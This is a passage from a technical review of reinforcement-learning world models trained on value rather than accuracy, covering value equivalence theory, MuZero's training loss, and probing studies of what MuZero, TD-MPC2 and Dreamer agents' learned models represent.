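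Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, show that training a model for decisions can make it misleading to people who want to read it. They fitted linear models to a simulated cancer treatment. The accuracy-trained model correctly learned that the next drug concentration depends only on the current concentration and on whether the patient receives a dose. The decision-trained model also gave tumour size and time an effect, and its error in predicting concentration was 3.936, compared with 0.142 for the accuracy-trained model. Another version, trained on a range of trade-offs between shrinking the tumour and limiting side effects, gave time a false effect in the opposite direction.

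The accurate model produced poor treatment plans because a linear model can't capture all of the dynamics, and this one's limited capacity went to details that mattered little for treatment. The false coefficients were therefore useful for planning, but they would mislead a doctor who read them as medical facts. Sharma and colleagues also found several decision-trained models with different coefficients that performed equally well in training but very differently once the trade-off changed.

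Prediction error alone doesn't show whether a model is good for planning. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) compared models in a grid world where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% reached the goal in 97% and 37% of trials, because the better one's errors concerned details that didn't affect the task. This result shows which errors matter, but it doesn't show that training creates useful errors, because none of the models learned through the planner. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and planning in visual tasks. Further training reduced prediction error in all 18 configurations, but on a task with a cube it didn't detectably improve the choice of plans.

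### Giving the model to a different planner

The mildest change to a planner is to let it look further ahead. Karkus, Hsu and Lee trained a network with 90 planning steps on small grids, then used it on maps of four real buildings. Doubling the steps to 180 raised the success rate in all four, from 40.8% to 83.4% in the largest. Using 450 steps raised it further in two buildings but slightly reduced it in the other two, in one case from 96.0% to 91.4%. With an accurate model, extra steps should only improve the value estimates. The researchers suggest that the learned model had overfitted to the number of steps used in training.

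A different kind of planner could do much worse. In the nine-square grid, a planner that fixes its whole route in advance would use the learned model to plan a move right, from A to C, and then a move down. But the first move would take the real robot to B, and the second would take it into the puddle at E. The model's error is harmless only if the planner checks the robot's real position after every move.

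In the other puddle problem, suppose that training settled on a failure rate of 0.6, and that someone then installs a more careful planner, which goes down only when the probability of still being at A is below 10%. This planner would move right three times with the true rate of 0.4, but five times with the learned rate, because the model exaggerates uncertainty that the planner already allows for. Karkus and colleagues acknowledge that adapting models in this way makes them less reusable, but consider that acceptable when no better design is known.

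A model may perform poorly with a new planner or task for reasons other than having learned to compensate for the old one. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary random errors in the relevant details did more harm when the planner looked further ahead. Training data can also be too narrow. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021), models trained on one task with a simulated walker mostly earned nearly as much reward on others, but a model trained on standing did much worse at running. To isolate compensation, one could train two models on the same data, one for accuracy and one through the old planner, and then test both with the new planner, much as Lee and colleagues did when they changed the trip.

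## Which world models does training on value allow?

A planner's faults can bias a world model towards particular errors, as in the puddle problems. But even with a faultless planner, a model trained on value can still be wrong, because many different models give the same values.

In a maze with one goal, the optimal value of a square is γᵈ, where d is the square's distance from the goal in steps. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that these values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which square it leads to when several are equally far away. If two squares are both five steps from the goal, a model that predicts the wrong one still predicts the right value. *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method, deliberately uses this freedom. Its model only has to predict a state with the right value for the current goal, even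 if the agent would actually reach a different state.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define this freedom exactly. Let v be any function that gives each state a number, and let T_π v be the result of applying the Bellman update, E[r + γv(s′)], to v under a policy π. A model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own version of the update, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

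T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

The model can predict the wrong next states as long as these averages are correct. Suppose three states are worth 0, 4 and 10, and an action actually leads to the state worth 0 or the one worth 10 with equal probability. The table compares these actual outcomes with a rival model's predictions.

| | Probability of the state worth 0 | Probability of the state worth 4 | Probability of the state worth 10 | Average value | Average if the states are instead worth 0, 10 and 0 |
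|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
| Rival model | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 8.3 |

If the rival model predicts the right reward, both models give the update r + 5γ, so a planner that uses only these values rates the action the same with either model. If the task then changes so that the three states are worth 0, 10 and 0, the action is worthless, but a planner using the rival model rates it highly.

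Each new function adds an equation that the model must satisfy, so enlarging either set can only remove models from the class. In the example, every model with an average of 5 gives the three states probabilities of

0.5 − 0.6t, t and 0.5 − 0.4t

for some t between 0 and 5/6. The truth has t = 0 and the rival has t = 5/6. Requiring the right average for the values 0, 10 and 0 as well forces t to be 0, which leaves only the truth. Adding the values 0, 8 and 20 instead would remove nothing, because they are just double the original ones. In general, a function that is a weighted sum of functions already in the set removes no models.

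Adding policies helps because training on a policy that mixes actions constrains only the model's average over them. If the policy picks two actions equally often, the model can overestimate one and underestimate the other by the same amount. Including a policy for each action that always takes that action rules this out.

With those policies, and as many independent functions as there are states, only the true environment remains. Consider a world with 100 states and 4 actions, whose transition table has 40,000 entries. Grimm and colleagues prove that, if the rewards are known, the number of dimensions in which the model can still vary is at most

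100 × (400 − mk)

for m independent policies and k independent functions. With four policies, each new function lowers this limit by 400, so it reaches zero at 100 functions. If the model's architecture can't represent the true environment, the class is then empty.

A larger class is useful when the model has limited capacity. Suppose a small model can represent only the rival above or a 30% chance of the state worth 0 and a 70% chance of the state worth 10. Conventional training, which maximises the likelihood of the observed transitions, would select the 30–70 model because the rival gives zero probability to something that happens half the time. Training on value would select the rival, because the 30–70 model has an average value of 7 instead of 5.

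The 2020 paper tested this on a grid of four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and a pole-balancing task. The researchers collected data with random actions, trained one model for likelihood and another for value equivalence, planned with each, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-trained models generally did better, especially when capacity was more limited. The researchers didn't switch the models to a new task, where the rival in the example fails.

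### Matching the value of every policy

Requiring correct updates for every function is stricter than planning needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every π in Π.

To check this, one can apply the model's Bellman update for a policy π to that policy's true value function, v_π, which the update should leave unchanged. This tests each policy only on its own value function, whereas the original definition tests every policy on every function in the set.

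This class can contain many models even when Π includes all possible policies. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects value, a model can predict anything about it.

All of these models are still sufficient for optimal planning. Every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, so the best policy in one is also the best in the other. The model only needs to match the values of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, because at least one of them is optimal. Without further information, the designer can't safely leave any of them out, since the omitted one might be the only optimal policy. But a world with 100 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, so training can't cover them individually. The guarantee also depends on the rewards, since new rewards would give the policies new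 values, which the model need not match.

In the four-room grid, Grimm and colleagues trained 120 randomly initialised models under each of several versions of the requirement. The looser the requirement, the more the trained models differed from one another, and the same was true among the models that supported optimal planning. They then ran the optimal policy inside one properly value-equivalent model. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow, but these errors balanced out so that every policy still had the right value. The model works perfectly for planning in that task, but if its nominal role is to predict where a move leads, it never learned that role.

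### How MuZero trains its model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known agent that trains its world model in this way. MuZero had no built-in knowledge of how the pieces move, but its play at Go, chess and shogi matched that of AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had the rules built in. It also set a new record on 57 Atari video games.

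MuZero has three networks. A representation network, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. A dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. A prediction network, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a policy (a probability for each action). The dynamics network serves as a world model, though it predicts hidden states instead of board positions or screens.

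To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows promising actions down the tree. When it reaches an action that hasn't been tried from that point in the tree, the search uses g to compute the next hidden state and f to evaluate it, then updates the value estimates along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, then picks its move with probabilities based on how often the search tried each one.

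For training, the system takes a stretch of real play and runs the dynamics network through the actions that the agent actually took, up to K = 5 steps ahead. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

loss = Σₖ [lʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖², for k = 0 to K

The predicted reward rᵏ should match the observed reward uₖ, and the predicted policy pᵏ should match the search's choice probabilities πₖ. The predicted value vᵏ should match zₖ, which is the final result in board games. In Atari, zₖ combines the next few rewards with a later value estimate from the search, so the model helps produce its own targets. The last term discourages large parameters θ. All three networks train together on this loss.

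The loss has no term that compares the hidden state g predicts with the one h would compute from the next real observation. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that hidden states need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw. DeepMind (2020) defends this choice by arguing that knowing an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modeling the pattern of the raindrops.

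### From MuZero's loss to value equivalence

The 2021 paper by Grimm and colleagues connects this loss to their theory. They simplify it by dropping the policy term, using squared errors, and replacing the search's value estimates with those of the prediction network. They also assume that the value errors aren't concentrated in states that the agent rarely visits. Under these conditions,

(proper value equivalence error)² ≤ C × (average loss)

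for some constant C. The error here is how far K Bellman updates in the model move the policy's true value function, which they should leave unchanged. If the loss is zero, the model therefore gives the right values.

The result covers only the policy that generated the data, but the guarantee of optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. A model could meet the single-policy condition and still give wrong values for a policy that the agent has never followed. To narrow this gap, the researchers stored MuZero's past policies and their value functions, and added a loss for them. This produced a small but significant improvement in the median score on the 57 Atari games. They did not measure whether the model's transitions became more accurate.

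The bound is also less informative when outcomes are random. No model can predict a coin flip, so the loss can't reach zero, and the model with the lowest loss may not be value equivalent.

### When the sampled loss favours a wrong model

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show how this can happen when the model itself is stochastic, meaning that it draws a next state at random. Training draws one next state from the model, observes another in the environment, and squares the difference between their values. If V̂ is the value of the model's state and V is the value of the real one, the expected loss is

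E[(V̂ − V)²] = (E[V̂] − E[V])² + Var(V̂) + Var(V)

Value equivalence requires only the first term to be zero. The last term is the environment's own randomness, which the model can't change. But the middle term penalises the model for being random, even if the environment is random too. For the states worth 0, 4 and 10, the losses are:

| Model | Average value | Variance of value | Expected loss | Loss without the variance penalty |
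|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: 0 or 10 with equal chances | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Rival: 4 with probability 5/6, 10 with probability 1/6 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The true model has the highest loss of the three. "Always 4" has the lowest, and no other model of these three states has a lower loss, although it is the only one of the three that gets the average wrong. More data won't change this ranking, because these are expected losses.

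Comparing the real value with the average value of several model samples reduces the penalty, because the variance term shrinks to Var(V̂)/k with k samples. In this example, the rival model then has a lower loss than "always 4" only with more than 5 samples, and the true model does only with more than 25.

Voelcker and colleagues propose a less demanding correction. The system can draw any number of samples from its own model, so it can estimate the variance penalty from two or more and subtract it. In expectation, the loss is then lowest for models with the right average value. This makes value-equivalent models optimal again, but it doesn't favor the true model over the rival, and the two tie in the last column of the table.

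MuZero's loss has another problem with stochastic models because it also trains the value estimates. Suppose the model is perfect, but it draws the state worth 0 when the real environment went to the state worth 10. The loss then pulls the value estimate for the first state towards 10. If this were the only source of training, both states would end up with an estimate of 5, and a planner could no longer distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. The variance correction doesn't fix this. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value estimates with an ordinary temporal-difference loss.

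In 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each, the corrected loss reliably gave the most accurate values, except where outcomes were nearly certain. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance with a simulated humanoid but had less effect with a simulated dog.

### Deterministic models in a random world

The original MuZero's dynamics network is deterministic, meaning it always predicts the same next hidden state for a given state and action. This avoids the variance penalty but seems unsuitable for a random environment. In the three-state example, a deterministic model can do no better than "always 4", because no state has a value of exactly 5.

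Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict value one step ahead if the states form a continuous, connected space and both value and the transition probabilities vary continuously. If some possible next states are worth less than the average and others more, a state between them is worth exactly the average, and the model can predict that state.

Suppose a robot's position runs from 0 to 10 metres along a corridor, and its value equals its position. If a slippery move takes it to either end with equal chances, the model can predict that it will be at 5 metres. This gives the right expected value, although the robot never ends up there. If the corridor has a side door at 5 metres, a planner that looks another step ahead might plan to go through it. The theorem covers only one step, so it doesn't rule out such mistakes. It also shows only that a suitable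 model exists, not that training will find it.

Many newer agents add an auxiliary loss that compares the predicted hidden state with the code for the next real observation. This trains the model to match real transitions, but for a deterministic model it can conflict with predicting value. Suppose the value of position x in the corridor is x²/10 instead, so the ends are still worth 0 and 10. The average position is 5, which is worth only 2.5, but the average value is 5, so the model would have to predict a position of about 7.1 to get the value right. Voelcker and colleagues note that the two losses agree in general only if value is a linear function of the code plus a constant.

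The simulator in the robot experiments is deterministic, but stochastic models still did better with the dog. A deterministic model did best with the humanoid. The researchers suggest that random predictions make it harder for the critic to exploit errors in the model. So the best kind of model may depend on more than whether the environment is random.

### Predictions in rotated coordinates

Training on value can also leave the encoder and the dynamics model using different coordinates. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, found this problem in a classic setting from control theory. The state changes linearly, with random noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the control input. The controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

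In the MuZero-style method, the encoder learns to produce a state whose squared length predicts the total cost over the next several steps. The dynamics model learns to predict the next state so that its squared length matches the total cost starting one step later. Rotating a state doesn't change its length, so the two modules can learn different rotations. This is the recoding problem again, except that the second module doesn't undo the first one's recoding.

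For example, suppose there is no noise and each step multiplies the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 0.9. The state (2, 0) should become (1, 0) and then (0.5, 0), with squared lengths of 1 and 0.25. A dynamics model that also rotates its output by 90 degrees predicts (0, 1) for the first step, which has the right squared length. One-step cost predictions would never reveal the error, because rotation doesn't change length. But from (0, 1) the model predicts (−0.9, 0), with a squared length of 0.81 instead of 0.25.

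To fix this, Tian and colleagues fit an alignment matrix that maps the predicted next state as closely as possible to the one the encoder computes from the next observations. Another fix is to predict costs several steps ahead, as MuZero does, because a mismatch would then usually spoil the later predictions. Tian and colleagues use the matrix because the multi-step loss is much harder to analyse.

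With the alignment step, the method is guaranteed, given enough data, to find a close-to-optimal controller with high probability. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of the training run. So training on costs alone can produce a model good enough for near-optimal control. This works partly because the researchers assume that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, which rules out the irrelevant background that a value-equivalent model can get wrong. Even so, the method recovers the state only up to a rotation, so an individual coordinate need not correspond to a physical quantity such as speed.

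### Which of the allowed models does training produce?

Value equivalence describes which models would pass a test, not which one a particular training run will find. Letcher and colleagues give an exact answer for a simple case, in which the model is a table of transition probabilities and the values are fixed. Their method adjusts the table by gradient descent until its Bellman updates reproduce the values. For each state and action, it converges to

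P = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here Q contains the action's value for each goal, and M contains the value of each possible next state for each goal. M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, the nearest thing to an inverse when M doesn't have one. The values determine the first term. The second term is what remains of the starting guess, P₀, and it disappears only if the goals differ enough to identify every transition.

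The starting guess therefore decides which of the equivalent models training finds. In the three-state example, suppose we also require the probabilities to add up to 1. A table that starts with equal probabilities ends at about 30%, 33% and 37% for the states worth 0, 4 and 10. One that starts at 10%, 80% and 10% ends at about 3%, 79% and 18%. Both give an average value of 5, but neither is close to the true probabilities. If the states' values then change to 0, 10 and 0, the two tables predict averages of 3.3 and 7.9, while the true average is 0. Neural networks don't follow this formula, but they also start from a guess, in their case random parameters, and a value loss is the same for all models that give the same values.

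Training on more goals reduces this freedom. If every action has only one possible outcome and no two states have the same value, one goal is enough to determine the model, because each value identifies a single next state. If outcomes are random, guaranteeing the correct model requires at least as many goals as states, though far fewer may be enough in practice. On three versions of the four-room grid, Letcher and colleagues recovered an almost perfect model from an agent's values with 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could push the agent, and 20 when it could be teleported.

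They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions, then extracted a model from its value estimates. A policy trained only inside that model was close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the agent's rewards had depended only on position. Training on value can therefore capture information about the environment that the rewards don't depend on. But the researchers extracted this model after training, and a dynamics network that trains alongside the value estimates, as MuZero's does, may not contain the same information.

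MuZero's loss may also constrain the model more than a single value function would. Grimm and colleagues (2020) note that the loss covers many action sequences, and that in Atari the network predicts a distribution over values, which adds more functions to match. They suggest that this may cover approximately everything needed for planning in complex environments, and that it may explain why MuZero outperformed similar agents. Even if they are right, a model could cover what planning needs without recovering the true dynamics, so only measurements on trained agents can show how much of the environment MuZero's model captures.

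## What do probes find in MuZero's learned model?

MuZero's loss does not directly constrain the predicted hidden states, so we can't infer from the loss what the dynamics network learns. To find out, several teams have trained and examined their own MuZero agents on a smaller scale than DeepMind's.

### Predicted states and encoded states

MuZero can compute the hidden state for a given moment in two ways, and the results may differ. It can use its encoder (the representation network), or it can unroll, meaning that the dynamics network starts from an earlier hidden state and applies the actions taken since then, one at a time.

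*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero's hidden state with the real state on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The real state consists only of the car's position and velocity, and the hidden state had four numbers, so both were small enough to plot. The encoder had recovered much of the real state space, although no loss trained it to do so. It had also distorted the space so that states a few moves apart lay close together, while states that looked similar but were many moves apart lay far from each other.

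The unrolled states moved into a completely different region from the encoded states, even with the same starting point and the same actions. This happened repeatedly in different experiments.

The predictions could still be right despite this separation. The prediction network reads both kinds of state, so it could learn one code for the encoder's states and another for the unrolled ones. This would resemble the rotated coordinates that Tian and colleagues found. MuZero's multi-step loss allows this, because it only requires the later predictions of reward, value and policy to be right.

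De Vries and colleagues also ran a "blindfold" test, which depends less on the code. The agent saw the real state only at fixed intervals and relied on unrolled states in between. Training had unrolled the model for only three steps, but every version solved MountainCar when it saw the real state once every ten steps. The unrolled states therefore held enough information to choose good actions for more steps than training required. With longer gaps, performance usually fell. These results come from a single run of each version.

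The researchers then tried two auxiliary losses to bring unrolled states closer to encoded ones. Contrastive regularization penalizes the squared distance between each unrolled state and the encoding of the corresponding real observation, with a stop-gradient on that encoding to guard against collapse. Decoding regularization adds a network that reconstructs the real observation from the unrolled state, and penalizes the squared reconstruction error.

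On MountainCar, both losses kept the two paths closer together and made the agent learn faster, especially the contrastive loss. One contrastive version solved the task even without seeing the real state for 200 steps, the length of a whole episode. However, plain MuZero eventually reached the same performance. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, plain MuZero succeeded about 75% of the time, and neither loss improved on that. The researchers suggest that the extra losses help most when rewards are rare, as on MountainCar, because rare rewards provide little information about how the environment works.

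### Accuracy depends on the policy that supplied the data

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested the model through its reward predictions, so they didn't need to know how the hidden states encode information. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land safely, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, in which a ball knocks out bricks. They saved copies of each agent during training.

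For a given state and a sequence of h actions, the value prediction error is

|Σₖ γᵏrₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₖ|, for k = 0 to h − 1

where rₖ is the reward that the agent would really receive and r̂ₖ is the reward that the model predicts. Suppose a balanced pole earns 1 per step and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If ten actions would really earn 6 before the pole falls, but the model predicts that it will stay up for all ten steps, the error is 4. To evaluate a whole policy, the researchers averaged the signed differences over the action sequences that the policy would choose, and only then took the absolute value. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in this average, so a low error for a policy doesn't guarantee a low error for each sequence.

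The first test evaluated the model on the policy that had collected its training data, where it should do best. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon increased to the length used in training, which was ten steps on CartPole and Lunar Lander and five on Breakout. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that supplied its data.

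Next, the researchers looked at actions that the agent would rarely take. From each sampled state, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions on CartPole and four on the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences in all three games and throughout training, and this trend seemed to strengthen as training went on. They suggest that the agent's policy had become more deterministic by then, which would also have made its data less varied.

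To improve on the current policy, a planner needs a model that can evaluate better policies accurately. He et al. tested this by using the model from each stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Every model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. On CartPole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, so a search with an early model could easily miss a better policy. The pattern was weaker on Breakout over five steps, perhaps because five steps leave little time for the rewards of different policies to diverge. Over 50 steps, the mismatch between stages was more pronounced, although all the errors were also much larger.

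Late models also did worse on early policies than on their own. They may have lost accuracy they once had on those policies, which would be a form of role drift, but the experiment can't show this. The researchers tested each model on states that the agent visited at that model's own stage of training, so early and late models faced different states. Testing both on the same states and the same policy would show whether the late models lost accuracy or never had it. The results do show that the model works best when both the starting state and the actions are familiar.

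### Search without the learned policy's guidance

MuZero's search normally favours actions that the learned policy considers likely. At each point in the tree, it picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found for the action so far, p(a) is its probability under the learned policy, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried the first of two actions 16 times and the second never, and their values look equal. If the policy gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the second term is about 0.29 for the first action and 0.10 for the other, so the search tries the first one yet again. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the terms are about 0.15 and 2.5, so it switches.

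He et al. removed this guidance by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so the result would depend more directly on the model. For comparison, they ran the same search with a perfect simulator of the game.

| Game | Learned model without guidance | Learned model with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Works to some degree, but much worse than the simulator | Better than the policy alone, but worse than the simulator |
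| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone, but worse than the simulator |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

This test is demanding because random play consists largely of action sequences that a trained agent would rarely choose, and because the search on Lunar Lander could look 128 steps ahead with a model that training had unrolled for only ten. But on CartPole and Lunar Lander, the same search held up better without guidance when it used the perfect simulator instead of the learned model. On Breakout, removing the guidance didn't hurt performance more with the learned model than with the simulator, so the failure there is weaker evidence against the model.

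Early in training on CartPole, the search explored trajectories closer to the learned policy when the policy guided it, and the model's value errors were smaller. The policy therefore not only proposes promising actions but also keeps the search in areas where the model is more accurate, a role that its name doesn't suggest.

### Decoded boards and screens

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied what the hidden states represent. They trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. They did this for two board games, 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. During training, they unrolled the model for five steps.

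When the researchers decoded the encoder's states from recent games, the stones on the boards were in the right places. The Atari screens were mostly right in outline, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pacman. Positions from the agent's earliest games, which differed from those it reached later, decoded less well, with some stones in the wrong places and some bricks, ghosts and balls missing. Like the models that He and colleagues tested, these networks did better on the kind of play they had seen recently.

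The decoded boards stayed accurate when the dynamics network unrolled a few steps, but were blurred after 20. When it unrolled a whole game from the first move, the decoded positions still followed the general course of the real game. In the Atari games, the decoded pictures did this only for five-step predictions. Over longer stretches they became much worse, especially for small or moving objects.

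Guei and colleagues attribute the difference to the visual complexity of Atari screens. The games' rules may matter too. A move in Gomoku adds one stone, and the dynamics network receives that move as an input, so it only has to update the board. In Ms. Pacman, the network also has to predict where the ghosts will go.

Decoding the states in a Gomoku search tree showed that MuZero's search also included impossible moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone had won. The decoded boards for these states were blurred, but the predicted values stayed close to the real result for about ten steps after the end of the game. Here the model kept the information the search needs even though its states no longer represented valid positions.

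### Can search correct the model's errors?

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because the search averages many predictions. If four value estimates are wrong by +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, their average has no error. To test this, they averaged the predicted values over 15 or 30 successive steps. In Go, the error was much smaller than for single predictions. In Gomoku, it levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference, because the model consistently overestimated or consistently underestimated the value. Such an error doesn't cancel out, but it does little harm if it is the same for every action, because the best action still has the highest predicted value.

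The evidence is indirect, since these averages follow the moves the agent played. A real search also averages over moves the agent would rarely choose, for which He and colleagues found larger errors. Their mathematical argument has a similar limitation, because they assume that the average error shrinks as the search adds more predictions.

A more direct test is to give the agent a larger search. This improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. Performance declined in Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. Averaging over simulations can apparently make up for the model's errors in some games, but in others a large search makes them worse.

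### Does the model represent the game?

Searching with the model improves the policy very little. He et al. therefore suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies than a network that evaluates only the current state, and less by acting as a simulator. The recognisable boards that Guei et al. decoded seem to be evidence against this suggestion.

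The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Breakout is the only game they share, and both found a weak model there. The clearest boards come from Go and Gomoku, which He et al. didn't test. A model can also produce recognisable states after ordinary moves and still mislead a search that tries unusual ones.

A more serious problem is that the decoder changed the model it was meant to reveal. Guei and colleagues trained it together with MuZero, and its loss covered both the encoded and the unrolled states, so training pushed both to contain the information needed to reconstruct the observations. A probe trained afterward on a frozen network could have used only the information already there. For the Atari games, Guei and colleagues also added a consistency loss, which pulls each unrolled state towards the encoding of the real observation, much like the contrastive loss of de Vries and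 colleagues.

The strength of these losses greatly affected the Breakout pictures. Most were wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less, and they were clearer at 25 or more, or when the consistency loss was on. The Go boards were clear at every weight, even 0.1, apart from a few misplaced stones at the lower weights. A weak loss is therefore enough to make Go states readable, and MuZero may well represent the board without these losses too. The Breakout pictures are much weaker evidence of what MuZero learns by itself.

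Guei and colleagues checked whether the decoder affected how well the agents played.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The paper concludes that adding a decoder had no significant effect on scores overall, but agents with similar scores can still have different hidden states. The Atari agents without a decoder weren't plain MuZero either, because they were still trained with the consistency loss.

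A cleaner experiment would train plain MuZero on Go, freeze it, train a decoder on its unrolled states, and then test the decoder on moves that the agent rarely plays. This still wouldn't show that MuZero uses the decoded information. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether two models that learn to predict Atari screens use the information that probes find in them. Shifting the models' hidden states in a direction that a probe had linked to a game feature, such as an object's position, changed their predictions correspondingly. The same intervention on MuZero could show whether its value estimates depend on the ball or the stones that a decoder finds.

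### Probes of newer agents

In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) froze a plain MuZero agent before probing it. The agent played Skyjo, a card game in which most cards start face down. Haile scored the probes with R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The probes scored 0.75 for the number of face-down cards and 0.48 for the total of the visible ones. The scores were negative for the total of the player's own hidden cards and for the total of the opponent's.

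Haile also trained a version to predict the winner and the final ranking, and gave it an input showing whose position it was evaluating. This raised the scores for the two hidden totals to 0.08 and 0.17. After 1,000 rounds of training, it won 75% of its games against plain MuZero. Like the decoder in Guei and colleagues' experiments, the added training goals changed what a probe could find, though here they were combined with an added input.

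The negative scores are odd, however, because the probes predicted the number of a player's face-down cards fairly well. An average Skyjo card is worth about 5, so the player's hidden total should rise by about 5 with each face-down card. The poor scores may therefore come partly from how Haile fitted or tested the probes. Haile also probed states from real decision points in the game, so the results are better evidence about the encoder than about the dynamics network.

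Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, examined the dynamics more directly in TD-MPC2, an agent for controlling robots. Like MuZero, it learns from rewards and values, but it also has a loss that matches predicted states to encoded ones. On a version of CartPole in which the agent first has to swing the pole up, they unrolled the model for ten steps and measured how much of the variation in the encoded states the predicted states could explain. This was 97% for an agent that received the true positions and velocities, but only 30% for one that received images. Giving the second agent the true velocities as well raised this to 81% but hardly changed its reward. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward did not correlate with the accuracy of predictions 30 steps ahead.

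A low score on this measure could again mean that the encoder and the dynamics network use different codes. The researchers also decoded the unrolled states into physical quantities such as position, and this second measure agreed well with the first. But they had trained the decoders on the encoder's states, so a dynamics network with its own code would score low on both.

They then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict reward, value and policy, and planned with the frozen dynamics network. Agents given the true state did as well as before. Those that worked from images did much worse on CartPole and a similar pendulum task, where their predictions were poor. The removed parts had apparently been making up for the inaccurate dynamics. They may have helped, for example, by letting the agent plan over a shorter horizon. The researchers note that swinging the pole up without them requires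 looking further ahead, where the image-based predictions drift.

Poor state prediction doesn't always make planning worse, though. *VPFlow* compared a model trained only on value with one trained to match the next encoded state. Matching states made the state predictions between ten and a hundred million times more accurate, but didn't improve the success rate on any of four datasets. On one, the success rate fell from 78% to 28%. The comparison is somewhat biased against state matching, because the state-matching model had no protection against collapse. On another dataset, it collapsed and never reached the goal.

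The same project found a pattern like the one He and colleagues saw in MuZero's guided search. Across 30 datasets, the agent succeeded 28% of the time without search. Searching over all possible actions lowered this to 10%, while restricting the same search method to actions the learned policy might produce raised it to 40%.

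## Are world models trained to predict observations reliable simulators?

MuZero's loss never compares the model's predictions with what the agent sees next, which may be why its model works poorly in unfamiliar play. DreamerV3 and similar agents do train their world models to predict observations. They also depend on the model more, because the policy learns from experience the model generates.

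### How a Dreamer agent learns from imagined experience

DreamerV3 trains in a repeating cycle. The actor collects real experience, the world model learns to predict it and to reconstruct each observation from its code, and the actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates. Each generated sequence starts from a stored moment of real experience. At each step, the actor chooses an action and the world model predicts what follows. After 15 steps, the critic's estimate replaces all later rewards. In the real environment, the actor picks actions directly, without looking ahead.

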